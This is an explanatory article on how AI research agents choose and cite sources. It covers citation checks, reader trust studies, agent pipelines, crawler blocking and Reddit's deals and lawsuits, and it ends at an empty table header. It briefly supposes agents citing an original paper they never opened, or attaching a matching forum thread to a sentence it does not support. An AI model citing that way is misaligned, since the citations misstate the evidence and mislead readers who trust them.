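# Source quality in AI research agents: forums, social media and summaries as evidence, and how to measure it

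## What a research agent is and what makes a source good evidence

A research agent is a language model that runs many web searches, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. Companies usually call this "deep research". A user asks a question, such as whether a new migraine drug is worth its price, and several minutes later gets a report of a few pages with links to its sources. The sources come from the open web, where one search can return a clinical trial, a drug maker's press release and a complaint on a forum. Source quality means how good a source is as evidence for the claim it is cited to support.

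*Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (Azime, Belay and Tonja, 2025) describes a research agent's work as a cycle of searching, reading and reasoning that the agent repeats until it has an answer. According to OpenAI's guide for software developers (2025), the model splits the request into sub-questions, searches the web, sometimes runs code to handle data, and then writes. Each citation in the finished text consists of a web address, a page title and the start and end of the passage it belongs to. A citation therefore links one passage to one page, so the same page can be an excellent citation for one sentence and a bad one for the next.

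A search engine leaves the choice of page to the user. Ouyang and Narechania (2026) point out in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* that a list of search results leaves trust with the linked websites, while a chat system writes the answer itself and picks references to support it. A search-augmented model writes its answer after one or a few searches. One example is Google's AI Overview, the short summary above many of its search results. A research agent searches for much longer. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes an agent that works through hundreds of online sources and finishes in tens of minutes. The two kinds of system differ only in degree, and one product can offer both. ChatGPT answers some questions after a quick search and spends far longer on others in its deep research mode, so a figure for "ChatGPT" means little unless we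 know which mode the researchers tested.

A longer process also includes more that the reader never sees. A retrieved source is any page that a search returned to the agent, and a cited source is a page that the finished report names as support for a statement. In early 2025, Azime and colleagues noticed that Google's agent went through many relevant pages but often didn't mention them.

Google was first to market with a research agent, Deep Research, which it announced for paying subscribers on December 11, 2024, in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024). OpenAI followed on February 2, 2025, and Perplexity, an AI search company, on February 14. Elon Musk's company xAI added a similar mode to its Grok model on February 19, and Anthropic launched one for Claude in April. By mid-2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Research* (Xu and Peng, 2025) had analyzed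 more than 80 commercial and non-commercial systems, though it defines the field broadly and includes some general agent software.

The early products have changed considerably since. Google's *Deep Research* product page lists the service as available in 150 countries and more than 45 languages. According to a February 2026 update to OpenAI's *Eine Einführung in Deep Research* (2025), the German version of the launch post, users can now restrict the agent's searches to websites they trust and interrupt a run to redirect it. Much of the published research on sources tested early 2025 versions, which ran on older models and lacked these controls.

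### Primary sources, summaries and user posts

Suppose a manufacturer recalls a child's car seat because the buckle jams. The recall notice is a primary source, the document in which a finding, rule, event or statement first appears. A newspaper story about the recall is a secondary summary, a page that reports what other documents contain. Survey papers, encyclopedia articles and AI-written digests are also secondary summaries. A Reddit thread in which parents compare their buckles is user-generated content, which is text or video that members of the public post or edit on platforms such as Reddit, YouTube, Quora or Wikipedia.

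These labels overlap, which causes a lot of confusion about "bad sources". "Primary" and "secondary" describe how far a page is from the origin of the information, while "user-generated" describes who put it online. A parent's post saying "my buckle jammed twice this week" is both user-generated and a primary source, since nobody reported that event earlier. A Wikipedia article on the recall is user-generated and a secondary summary. Whether a study counts Wikipedia as user-generated can change its headline figure, so the choice needs to be stated each time.

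So no kind of page is good evidence for every claim. The notice is enough to establish that the recall covers seats made in March, and the thread is almost no help with that. But the thread is better evidence that parents were complaining weeks before the company acted, which the notice may not mention at all. Similarly, a forum thread about a drug can show what some patients went through, including the nausea and the fights with insurers. It is poor evidence of what the drug does, because the people who post are not a fair sample of the people who take it and the thread has no comparison group.

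OpenAI builds some of this into a sample prompt for its research agent, where the preferred source depends on the question. For scientific questions, OpenAI tells the agent to prefer the original paper over "survey papers or secondary summaries". For products and travel, it tells the agent to prefer official websites over aggregators, but allows a shop like Amazon when the user wants customer reviews.

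A general score for a page can't show how well it supports a particular claim. Ouyang and Narechania grade references from 1 to 4 on currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Their worked example, a post on a personal blog, gets 4 for currency and relevance, 3 for purpose, 2 for accuracy and 1 for authority. Its total of 14 out of 20 is not far below the 15.48 that ChatGPT's references averaged in their July 2025 data. The post might deserve the 14 as a record of its writer's opinion. But if it is cited for a medical claim, its low scores for authority and accuracy matter most, and the total hides them.

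### Four questions about a citation

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, observe that most tests of AI systems grade the answer and ignore the quality of the pages it cites. Even among tests that do look at the pages, "the citations were good" can mean several different things. Azime and colleagues already keep the authority of a source apart from whether its link works. A full check involves four questions:

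- Does the link open? This is link validity.
- If it doesn't, did the page ever exist? A dead address with an archived copy is a stale URL: the page was once there. A dead address with no archived copy is a hallucinated URL, meaning that the model probably made it up.
- Does the page support the claim? This is citation support.
- Was it the right page to cite? This is source correctness: whether the page is authoritative for the claim and is where the information comes from.

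An invented example shows how they can diverge. In a trial of the drug dorvexin, patients who took it went from eight migraine days a month to five, while patients on a placebo, a dummy pill, went from eight to six. The drug therefore accounts for about one day of the three-day drop. A research agent writes, "Dorvexin prevents three migraine days a month." The table lists four citations the agent might attach to that sentence.

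| Cited page | Link opens? | Page ever existed? | Supports the sentence? | Right page to cite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial report, at an address the journal no longer uses | No | Yes, an archive holds a copy | No | Yes |
| A plausible address on the journal's site, with no archived copy | No | Probably not | Nothing to read | Nothing to judge |
| The trial report, at its current address | Yes | Yes | No, the drug's own effect is about one day | Yes |
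| A forum thread in which a patient credits dorvexin with "three fewer migraine days a month" for everyone who takes it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The forum thread is the hardest of these to catch. The link works and the wording matches, so a checker who only tests whether the page supports the claim would pass it. A checker who insisted on the trial report would have found the placebo group. When the agent cited the trial report at its current address, it chose the right page but misread it. That citation would have passed every test if the agent had written "about one day a month more than placebo".

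If a link is dead and web archives have no copy of the page, that suggests the address was invented but doesn't prove it, because archives miss many real pages. The stale link in the table does have an archived copy, which shows the error.

The four questions don't test whether the claim is true. An agent can cite a hallucinated URL for a correct claim, or a live page that states a false claim word for word.

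### What readers do with citations

The evidence is that readers mostly don't check citations, and that seeing a link reassures them anyway. This makes the problem of bad citations more serious.

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people in March 2024 to put ten questions of their own to a website that passed the questions on to ChatGPT. Each person got answers with no citation, one citation or five. Some participants got links that the researchers called valid, which came from a Google search on the text of the answer. Others got random links from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

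Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random links less than answers with valid ones. The people who inspected the links probably account for that gap, since a citation appeared only as a number until someone moved the mouse over it and saw the address. When participants inspected random links, their average trust rating was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be chance. Even the "valid" links came from a search run after ChatGPT had written its answer, so they led to pages on the right subject but not to the answer's sources.

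Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 participants representative of American adults. They showed people AI answers collected from Google on nine public questions, from gun control to vaccine schedules, and gave some of them reference links. The links raised trust, and did so just as much when they were broken or invented. The difference between invented links and random ones may explain the apparent conflict with the result on random links. A link taken from an unrelated question often has an address that is plainly off the subject, while an invented one can look right until someone clicks it. The larger experiment is probably the better guide for research agents, whose bad links tend to look plausible.

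Li and Aral found that links clearly increased trust for questions on inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI. For healthcare and vaccines, the effect was not statistically significant, so we don't yet know whether links reassure readers of medical answers, which matters for the dorvexin case.

Studies that recorded behavior agree fairly well that people seldom check sources. Ding and colleagues counted hovering over a citation as a check, and participants did this on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10%. That is a generous definition, since hovering reveals only an address. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits,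 compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the summary, because long searches and questions trigger summaries more often than short searches do, and people may want different things from them.

Ouyang and Narechania watched 12 students use nine chat systems and told them to judge whether each answer was accurate. Even with ChatGPT, which had the highest rates of the nine, the students hovered over references at a rate of about 22% and clicked at about 12%. Satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but the students had an explicit reason to check the references.

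Surveys give higher numbers. In Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of all respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original news source, against 19% for search engines. Only 9% used chatbots for news, so among those users the share is a little under half. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, cites a British survey by the polling firm Ipsos in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. People tend to overstate how often they check sources, and the Reuters Institute warns that its figures may be off in either direction. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* describes a leaked OpenAI file with a much lower rate, in which users clicked 0.69% of the times that ChatGPT displayed links to one popular page. A leaked file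 about a single page is weak evidence, and because an answer can display many links, the rate would be low even if most readers opened one.

None of these studies followed people as they read a research agent's report. Someone who has waited twenty minutes for a report on a drug may well check more than someone who glances at a summary above the search results, which had a median length of 67 words in the Pew Research Center data. The report also has far more links to check. Doubt seems to be part of the reason people go to the source. Chatbot users in the Reuters Institute survey were more likely than search users to say they clicked to verify the news, and Ding and colleagues found lower trust where people had inspected the citations. Those people weren't assigned to check, so their distrust may have led them to inspect the citations or resulted from what they found.

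## How a web page becomes a cited source

Most readers never open the links, so the agent's choice of page usually goes unchecked. AI companies disclose little about how their agents choose pages. The fullest public accounts are OpenAI's developer documentation and Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 post about Claude's research mode. Both describe systems from mid-2025 and leave gaps that outsiders can fill only by inference.

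A user might ask an AI research agent whether dorvexin, the invented drug from earlier, is worth its price. The best evidence of what the drug does is the trial report, which shows a benefit of about one migraine day a month over placebo. Other sources online include the maker's press release, a health site's list of "the 10 best new migraine drugs" and the forum thread where the claimed benefit is three days. The agent could cite any of these. The table lists the stages between the question and the finished report.

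| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Public description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the question | The user's request | Sub-questions with instructions | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Writing queries | A sub-question | Search phrases | Anthropic, in part |
| Searching | A query | A ranked list of links with short extracts | None of the index or the ranking |
| Picking pages to read | The list | A few addresses to open | Anthropic's example prompts |
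| Opening pages | An address | The page's text, or an error | The tools, but not how often they fail |
| Choosing what to keep | The text | Passages that look useful | Anthropic, in outline |
| Condensing | Those passages | Short notes | Anthropic, in outline |
| Writing | The notes | A draft | Very little |
| Attaching citations | The draft and the pages | The report with its links | Anthropic; OpenAI for the format only |

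### From question to search query

In ChatGPT, a smaller model asks the user clarifying questions, and a model then rewrites the request as detailed instructions before the research model starts work. According to OpenAI, developers who call the research model directly get neither step unless they build it themselves.

In Anthropic's system, a lead agent plans the research and creates subagents, separate agents that work in parallel on different parts of the question. It tells each subagent what to find, which tools and sources to use, and where its task ends. For dorvexin, a sensible plan has one subagent look for the drug's effect against placebo and another for its price and its rivals' prices. If the lead agent instead asks a subagent "what do patients get out of dorvexin?", the subagent is more likely to visit the forum than to look for a trial.

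Anthropic had a similar problem with short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Agents find sources for a neglected part of the question only by luck.

Each subagent then writes search queries. Anthropic's agents tended to write long, specific queries that returned few results, so the company told them to start with short, broad ones and narrow down. That probably helps in most cases, but a short query like "Dorvexin migraine" will mostly match pages written for the public, while the trial report may use the drug's laboratory code and the phrase "monthly migraine days". The agent has to pick up those terms from its first results and search again.

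Agents don't always change their approach when a search fails. FutureSearch's *How Deep Research Agents Fail*, a company blog post about early versions of these products, describes Perplexity's agent running essentially the same search six times for the number of excess deaths per million people in the UK. The answer was in structured data of the kind that the statistics site Our World in Data publishes, but the agent never changed its approach to find it.

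Developers who use OpenAI's research model can read every query it wrote and summaries of its reasoning, so they can tell whether it ever searched for a trial. ChatGPT hides much of this from ordinary users.

### What a search returns

A web search looks through an index rather than the live web. The index is a stored record of pages that a crawler (a program that visits pages automatically) collected earlier, and the search ranks the pages that match. If the index lacks the trial report, the agent will find it only by following a link from another page. Neither OpenAI's guide nor Anthropic's post names the index its agent uses or explains the ranking, so any account of why a particular page ranked first is partly guesswork.

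The best evidence on how search ranking affects agents' choice of sources comes from Anthropic. Human testers noticed that its early agents consistently chose content farms, sites that publish cheaply produced articles designed to rank high in searches, over authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. The agents seem to have treated search rank as a guide to quality, though the content farms' articles may also have looked like closer answers to the question.

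Anthropic doesn't say how many testers there were, how often the agents picked a content farm, or which search engine supplied the results. The episode is still informative because human testers noticed the problem, and Anthropic presents it as an example of what people find and automated tests miss. Anthropic also used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, and one of the judge's criteria was whether the agent used primary sources over weaker secondary ones.

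For dorvexin, the "10 best" list would probably rank above the trial report. The list has the drug's name, the word "best" and perhaps a price, and its publisher wrote it for this kind of search. The trial report might appear on the second page of results, as a PDF whose title doesn't resemble what people would search for.

Each search result usually comes with a snippet, an extract of a line or two. In Anthropic's published example prompts, one tool returns snippets and another retrieves the full page, and Anthropic tells subagents to open the most promising results. OpenAI's agent also has separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding text within it. So an agent can take a claim from a snippet without reading the page, although neither company says how often this happens.

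A snippet could easily lead the agent to the wrong answer about dorvexin. Suppose it reads "patients taking dorvexin went from eight migraine days a month to five" and breaks off before the sentence about placebo. The statement is true and comes from the right source, but the agent will draw the wrong conclusion from it. Searching within a page carries a similar but smaller risk, because an agent that jumps to "migraine days" may miss the paragraph on how the researchers ran the trial.

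Agents also have a limited number of tool calls, which are single actions such as running a search or opening a page. Anthropic's example prompt for subagents suggests fewer than five calls for a simple task and up to 15 for a very hard one. The absolute limit is 20 calls and about 100 sources, after which the system shuts the subagent down. OpenAI lets developers cap the number of calls to control cost and waiting time. Each page an agent reads in full uses a call it could have used for another search, which gives it a reason to settle for what it already has.

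### Pages that an agent can't open

An agent can end up citing a secondary source because it can't read the page that leads to the original. FutureSearch asked two agents to find the original source of a claim that the United States needs over 200,000 more cybersecurity workers. The news site SecurityWeek had credited the number to CyberSeek, a website with an interactive map of the job market. OpenAI's agent couldn't read the map, gave up and named the wrong source, even though it had come across a mention of job postings data from a company called Lightcast. Perplexity's agent kept searching and correctly traced the claim to that data. This was a single question put to two early products, so it is weak evidence of which is better.

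Paywalls probably have a similar effect. Journals often show a summary of a paper for free and charge for the rest. An agent that hits a paywall can rely on the summary, look for a free copy or use a news story about the paper. If it uses the news story and the reporter left out the placebo group, no later step will restore that detail. Neither OpenAI's guide nor Anthropic's post explains what the agents do at a paywall, and the effect on citations is an inference.

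Other sites try to keep AI crawlers out, usually with robots.txt, a small file that lists unwanted crawlers and the pages they should avoid. Compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined these files at 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets for accuracy and bias. In May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites, up from 23% and 4.6% in September 2023.

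The paper is mainly about training data, and a site can block the crawlers that collect it while still admitting a program that opens one page for one user. Many reputable sites refuse both. About 45% of them disallowed ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT uses when it opens pages at a user's request, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites. An agent that used this name and obeyed robots.txt files would have lost access to nearly half of the reputable news sites but very few of the misinformation sites.

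It is less clear whether this leads to worse citations, because crawlers can ignore a request in a file. To test whether sites actually block crawlers, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues loaded each site's homepage under a neutral name and again under the names of AI crawlers. The rates for ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, were nearly the same, with 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocking it. Reputable sites blocked another name, Anthropic-AI, more often than misinformation sites did (18.0% against 10.2%). The asymmetry in requests therefore most affects agents that obey them. Earlier research cited in the paper found that the major AI crawlers generally do, but the researchers didn't check this themselves.

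The study also covers only news, so it doesn't show whether medical journals or government agencies block agents more than forums do, the comparison that matters for dorvexin. But it does show that access can differ between products and change quickly. In July 2024, a month after press reports that Perplexity's crawler had ignored robots.txt, 26 reputable sites that had allowed the crawler partial access blocked it completely.

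Fehrensen (2026) reports in *Ende des offenen Webs* that Amazon and Yelp also block autonomous agents such as Meta's Muse, because a machine doesn't look at advertisements or linger on the site. OpenAI's sample prompt recommends Amazon for customer reviews, but an agent can't follow that advice if Amazon blocks it.

### Reddit's deals and lawsuits

Reddit is the clearest case of access depending on contracts. CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) recounts that Reddit announced a licensing deal with Google worth $60 million a year in February 2024. Reddit later made a deal with OpenAI too. Around June 25, 2024, it changed its robots.txt to refuse every crawler. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that Google apparently received a different version of the file. He thought the licensing deal probably explained this, though nobody had confirmed it.

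After that, a company without a license had no approved way to crawl Reddit, but Reddit posts still appeared in Google's results. On October 22, 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three companies that supply proxies or tools for scraping (collecting web content automatically), according to Law360's *The Future Of Gen AI Training Amid Reddit Data Scraping Suit* (2025). One of the three, SerpApi, sells automated access to search results.

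Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, describes Reddit's allegations. Google uses a system called SearchGuard, which includes CAPTCHAs, to keep automated visitors away from its results pages. SerpApi's tool allegedly gets past SearchGuard by imitating human visitors. Perplexity then allegedly extracts snippets of Reddit posts from the results and stores them in a database it uses to write answers. If that is right, a Reddit post can become a source without Perplexity opening the page on Reddit.

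At the end of July 2026, a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). The main claims rest on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The defendants argued that SearchGuard isn't a lock because any human can read the same text. The judge disagreed, comparing it to a door that uses facial recognition to open only for residents. He dismissed one claim under the Act and the claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition. Reddit hasn't proved its allegations, because at this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

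Another judge had recently dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi but let Google refile, as Mike Masnick reported on the blog Techdirt. Reddit did better partly because it had described the terms of its license with Google in more detail. We don't yet know whether agents can lawfully get Reddit posts through somebody else's search results.

The judge also took seriously the point that scraping defeats Reddit's delete function. People who write about addiction or fertility may do so because they can remove the post later. Scraping could also lead to stale URLs in citations, because an agent could quote a stored snippet of a post that its author has since deleted, and a reader who followed the link would find nothing.

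In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit had discussed cutting off Google's access to its content for AI. According to The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content*, Reddit objects that Google's AI summaries answer people's questions on the results page, so fewer of them click through to Reddit and see its advertisements. Reddit's executives reportedly want Google to pay by use instead of a flat fee. Quartz (2026) reported that the original deal was close to ending and that the two companies were discussing a renewal.

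In late October, Reddit said it would push visitors to log in. Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026) describes this as the end of decades of free browsing for people and bots. In the second quarter, about 60% of Reddit's daily visitors were logged out (77.7 million of 130.3 million), according to Rijo (2026) in *Reddit plans to make logins the norm*. But the homepage will stay open, as Fischer (2026) reports in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, and Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wants people who arrive from a search engine to see the post they clicked on.

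How this affects research agents depends on details that Reddit hasn't settled. An agent with licensed access may be unaffected. One that follows a search result like an ordinary visitor might get the post without the replies, which often contain corrections. In the dorvexin thread, for example, it might miss a mention of the placebo group in the second comment.

These contracts make it harder to interpret counts of how often agents cite forums. A product may cite Reddit heavily because its model tends to choose forum posts or because the company behind it pays for them. Counts made before October 2026 also date from a time when Reddit was more open to agents than it may be in 2027.

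News and magazine sites, like forums, could become harder for agents to reach. USA Today, Reuters, Politico, The Economist and the magazine publisher People Inc. are reconsidering how they work with Google. The Next Web reports that Google sent Politico 23% fewer visitors in June 2026 than a year earlier, and the drop at Business Insider was more than 85%. Google lets publishers opt out of AI training, but opting out can hurt their ranking in ordinary search. Britain's competition regulator has ordered Google to offer an opt-out without that penalty. If many newspapers use that opt-out, agents could lose the original reporting and be left with sites that rewrite it.

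### From page to notes to citation

If the agent finds the trial report and can open it, a subagent decides what to keep. Anthropic calls its subagents intelligent filters. Each one reads its sources, judges the results and sends its findings to the lead agent, which can't read everything itself. The lead agent can hold about 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) before the system starts cutting text, so it saves its plan separately at the start.

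Condensing is useful, but it can leave out facts the lead agent needs. A subagent might read the whole trial report and send back "dorvexin: eight migraine days down to five, randomized trial". The note is accurate, but the lead agent can't tell from it that patients on placebo improved too. It could ask for more research, but the note gives it no reason to.

The note can also omit the original source of a fact. Suppose the subagent reads the "10 best" list, which mentions the trial and links to it. If the subagent records the finding with the list's address, the final report will cite the list, not the trial. This is probably a common reason that reports cite summaries instead of originals, but that is an inference from how the system works, and neither company has published how often it happens.

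The lead agent then writes the report from its notes. The companies say least about this stage. If the user asks whether a drug is worth the price, the agent may write "Dorvexin prevents three migraine days a month" because that is shorter and answers the question more clearly than an accurate statement would.

In Anthropic's system, a separate agent, the CitationAgent, adds the citations after the report is finished. It receives the report and the documents and works out where each citation should go. Anthropic's example prompts allow it to add citations but not to change the text, and the system rejects its work if even the spacing differs, so it can't correct a wrong sentence. The trial report is a poor match for the sentence about three migraine days because it attributes only one day to the drug, while the forum thread matches almost word for word. A citation agent that looks for the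 closest support could reasonably pick the thread, even if the number came from a careless note about the trial.

No published log shows this happening, but the order of the steps makes it possible, so a report could cite a different page from the one its author used.

OpenAI doesn't explain how its model picks a page for each claim. Each citation is supposed to mark the passage it belongs to, but in OpenAI's example the marked passage contains only the link. The sample program prints the 100 characters before the link to show the developer which claim it supports, but those characters start partway through a sentence about the drug semaglutide. A person or program checking the citation has to guess how much of the preceding text the page is meant to support.

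Even the companies that build research agents have trouble telling at which step a source was lost. Users complained to Anthropic that its agents were failing to find obvious information, and its engineers couldn't tell whether the agents were writing bad queries, choosing poor sources or hitting a broken tool until they began recording each step. Outside researchers usually have only the question and the finished report, so they can count bad citations far more easily than they can explain them.

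### Source rules in prompts

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent what a good source looks like. After its testers found the content farms, Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the prompts, which it says "helped resolve this issue". This is encouraging, but Anthropic gives no before-and-after figures, and "helped" suggests that some of the problem remained.

Anthropic also put example prompts from the system online, as Willison pointed out at the time. They may not match what the product uses today. In the prompt for subagents, Anthropic mostly describes warning signs and doesn't rank types of website. It tells the agent to watch for:

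- news aggregators that stand in for the original source
- false authority, and claims credited to nobody in particular
- marketing language and spin
- speculation, unconfirmed reports and selective use of data

The subagent is supposed to report such problems to the lead agent instead of passing the claims on as facts. This is sensible because doubts about a claim would otherwise be the first thing lost when the findings are condensed. Anthropic also tells the subagent never to use a tool called "evaluate_source_quality" because it is broken, so the model has to judge sources itself.

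The preference for original papers in OpenAI's sample prompt can easily get lost before the research starts. OpenAI gives this instruction to the smaller model that rewrites the user's request, and that model has to pass it on to the research model. Developers who skip the rewriting step lose the instruction unless they add it elsewhere. The prompt is a suggestion for developers, so it doesn't show what ChatGPT's own agent receives.

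The rules can also conflict. "Is dorvexin worth its price?" is both a scientific question and a shopping question. OpenAI's prompt favors the original paper for science and official sites, such as the manufacturer's, for products. In this case, the manufacturer is the company with the most to gain from a flattering number. Another rule favors sources in the language of the query, so somebody who asks in Portuguese about a trial published in English could get a Portuguese news story. OpenAI doesn't say which preference takes priority.

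In a separate example about semaglutide, OpenAI asks for reliable, up-to-date sources and lists peer-reviewed research, health organizations, regulators and drug companies' earnings reports. An earnings report is a primary source for how much of a drug the company sold, but weak evidence that the drug works. The instruction doesn't match any of the four to a kind of claim.

Anthropic's experience suggests that telling an agent how to judge sources helps up to a point, but no instruction will add a missing paper to the index or get the agent past a paywall. Some users still expect an easy fix. lawsen, who writes a newsletter with advice on these tools, compares a credulous agent to an intern who relies on the first clickbait they find. You would explain to the intern how to judge sources and ask them to try again. Guides to judging sources are all over the internet, so a language model ought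 to know them already.

A strict rule to cite original papers could even make things worse. An agent may find a survey paper that describes a trial, fail to open the trial report, and cite the report anyway, using the survey's wording. The citation would look better, but the evidence would still come from the survey. Anthropic's early agents also sometimes searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and requiring originals seems likely to encourage that.

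### Restricting the search to trusted sites

Since February 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to limit a research run to websites they trust. This should keep other sites out entirely, whereas the agent can ignore a rule in a prompt. For dorvexin, a user could allow only a few medical journals and the drug regulator. That would exclude the forum thread and the "10 best" list, leaving the trial report with far fewer competing pages.

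Most information about the price would also be lost, because pharmacies and insurers publish it. The agent might also miss early complaints about a side effect, or a blog post in which a statistician points out a mistake in the trial. The user may not notice, because a report doesn't normally list what the agent wasn't allowed to see. How much is lost will vary a great deal with the question, and OpenAI's guide for developers gives no figures for it.

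Blocking makes the loss bigger. If someone allowed an agent to use only ten reputable news sites, similar to those Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied in May 2025, the publishers of four or five would have asked ChatGPT's page-opening program to stay away. If the program complied, the agent would have to build its report on the other five or six.

Restricting a search to a list of websites also doesn't ensure that an agent cites primary sources. The journal that published the dorvexin trial probably publishes survey papers, editorials and letters on the same domain. Restricting the search to that journal excludes the forum, but the agent can still cite a survey paper instead of the trial. Users who care about a particular answer can run the question with and without the restriction and see which claims appear only without it.

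## How much agents cite forums and social platforms

The claim that AI tools rely on social media became more common in 2025. Most of the numbers behind it came from companies that sell generative engine optimization, which helps brands appear in AI answers. One of these companies, Profound, analyzed more than a billion ChatGPT citations and found that Reddit accounted for over 10% of them that summer, according to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT referral traffic to websites drops by 52% in one month*. Stan Ventures, a marketing agency, reported data from the software company Semrush showing that Reddit appeared in nearly 60% of sampled ChatGPT answers in early August 2025. Promptwatch, another tracking company, put Reddit at only 3.2% in September, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026).

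Timing explains some of the gap, because Reddit's share fell steeply in mid-September that year. By October 2, when CJR published its article on Reddit's success with AI, ChatGPT was already citing Reddit far less. But much of the gap comes from what each company counted. Semrush counted answers that linked to Reddit, while Profound counted individual citations.

Academic comparisons mostly contradict the claim. In those that measured forum links directly, ordinary Google results contained more of them than most AI answers did. The result changes if YouTube and Wikipedia count as user-generated content. Nearly all of the evidence concerns search-augmented models, so we can infer much less from it about research agents.

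### One set of reports, many percentages

Suppose a research agent writes ten reports, four about products and six about medical evidence. For each report it retrieves 100 pages and cites 20 of them. Reddit threads make up 150 of the 1,000 retrieved pages. Each of the four product reports cites one Reddit thread, and so do two of the medical reports. Every report also cites two Wikipedia articles, and four reports cite a YouTube video. Someone could publish any of these figures about the ten reports:

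| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's share of citations in the medical reports | 2 of 120 | 1.7% |
| Reddit's share of all citations | 6 of 200 | 3% |
| Share of retrieved Reddit threads that the agent cited | 6 of 150 | 4% |
| Share of citations that go to Reddit or YouTube | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| Reddit's share of retrieved pages | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |
| Share of citations that go to Reddit, YouTube or Wikipedia | 30 of 200 | 15% |
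| Reports with at least one Reddit link | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Product reports with at least one Reddit link | 4 of 4 | 100% |

Reddit appears in 60% of AI reports but accounts for 3% of their citations. The 3% is the better guide to how much of the evidence comes from Reddit, and the 60% to how often readers will find a Reddit link in a report. Neither figure shows whether a thread supported the main conclusion or a minor detail such as packaging.

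The share of reports that cite a site at least once also rises with the number of citations per report. If a share *p* of an agent's citations go to Reddit, and each citation is independent, a report with *n* citations contains at least one Reddit link with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 3%, that probability is 9% for a chatbot answer with three links, 46% for a report with 20 and 84% for a report with 60. These numbers are rough, since real citations aren't independent and some questions attract several threads. But a research agent could appear to cite Reddit much more than a chatbot even if both picked sources in the same way.

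Promptwatch's *ChatGPT Citation Drop After GPT-5.3* (2026) shows that the average number of sources in a ChatGPT answer fell around March 4, 2026. With fewer sources per answer, the share of answers with a Reddit link would probably have fallen too, even if Reddit's share of citations stayed the same.

Promptwatch leaves answers without citations out of its citation shares, according to Flize, another company in this market. This can greatly raise the share of answers that cite Reddit, but it doesn't change Reddit's share of all citations, because the omitted answers have no citations to count.

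In the invented set, Reddit also accounts for 15% of retrieved sources but only 3% of cited ones. ChatGPT seems to have a similar gap. According to the marketing agency 97th Floor, the software company Ahrefs found that ChatGPT retrieves Reddit pages constantly but cites them less than 2% of the time. Someone who counted only retrieved pages would conclude that ChatGPT depends heavily on Reddit, but counting only citations would miss any influence that the uncited threads had on the answers.

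### AI answers compared with ordinary search

A Reddit share of 10% is hard to judge without a comparison. Most people's alternative to an AI answer is a page of search results, and ordinary Google results contain many forum links.

Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, ran 4,706 queries through ordinary Google search and five AI products in September 2025. The queries included real Bing searches, questions people had asked a chatbot, political topics and shopping searches such as "crocs worth it". A language model sorted the cited websites into ten types, one of which combined social media and user forums. Ordinary search drew up to 35% of its links from this type, though that figure is the top of a range and doesn't represent ordinary search in general. OpenAI's two GPT-4o systems used such sites less and relied heavily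 on company websites and encyclopedias.

One of the GPT-4o systems could choose whether to search, and it usually didn't. Its typical answer had no links, so measuring the share of answers that cite a given type of website would make it seem to avoid every type. The other system always searched and typically gave about four links per answer. Its light use of forums is better evidence of how a search-augmented model picks sources, although the model is now old.

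*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on forums. It used 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google around 2018, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. Ordinary search results included Reddit for 42% of the questions, compared with 7% for AI Overviews. The figures were 36% and 10% for Facebook, and 24% and 8% for Quora.

The sixfold difference for Reddit exaggerates how much AI Overviews avoid it. Google produced an overview for only 57.8% of the 11,000 questions, and the 7% appears to be a share of all of them. If so, Reddit was in about 12% of the overviews. Ordinary results also had more than twice as many links per question, which gives any website more chances to appear. The gap is narrower in the table below, where the middle three columns give each type's share of all the websites a system cited.

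| System | Social media and forums | Video and streaming | Encyclopedias and reference | Average links per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
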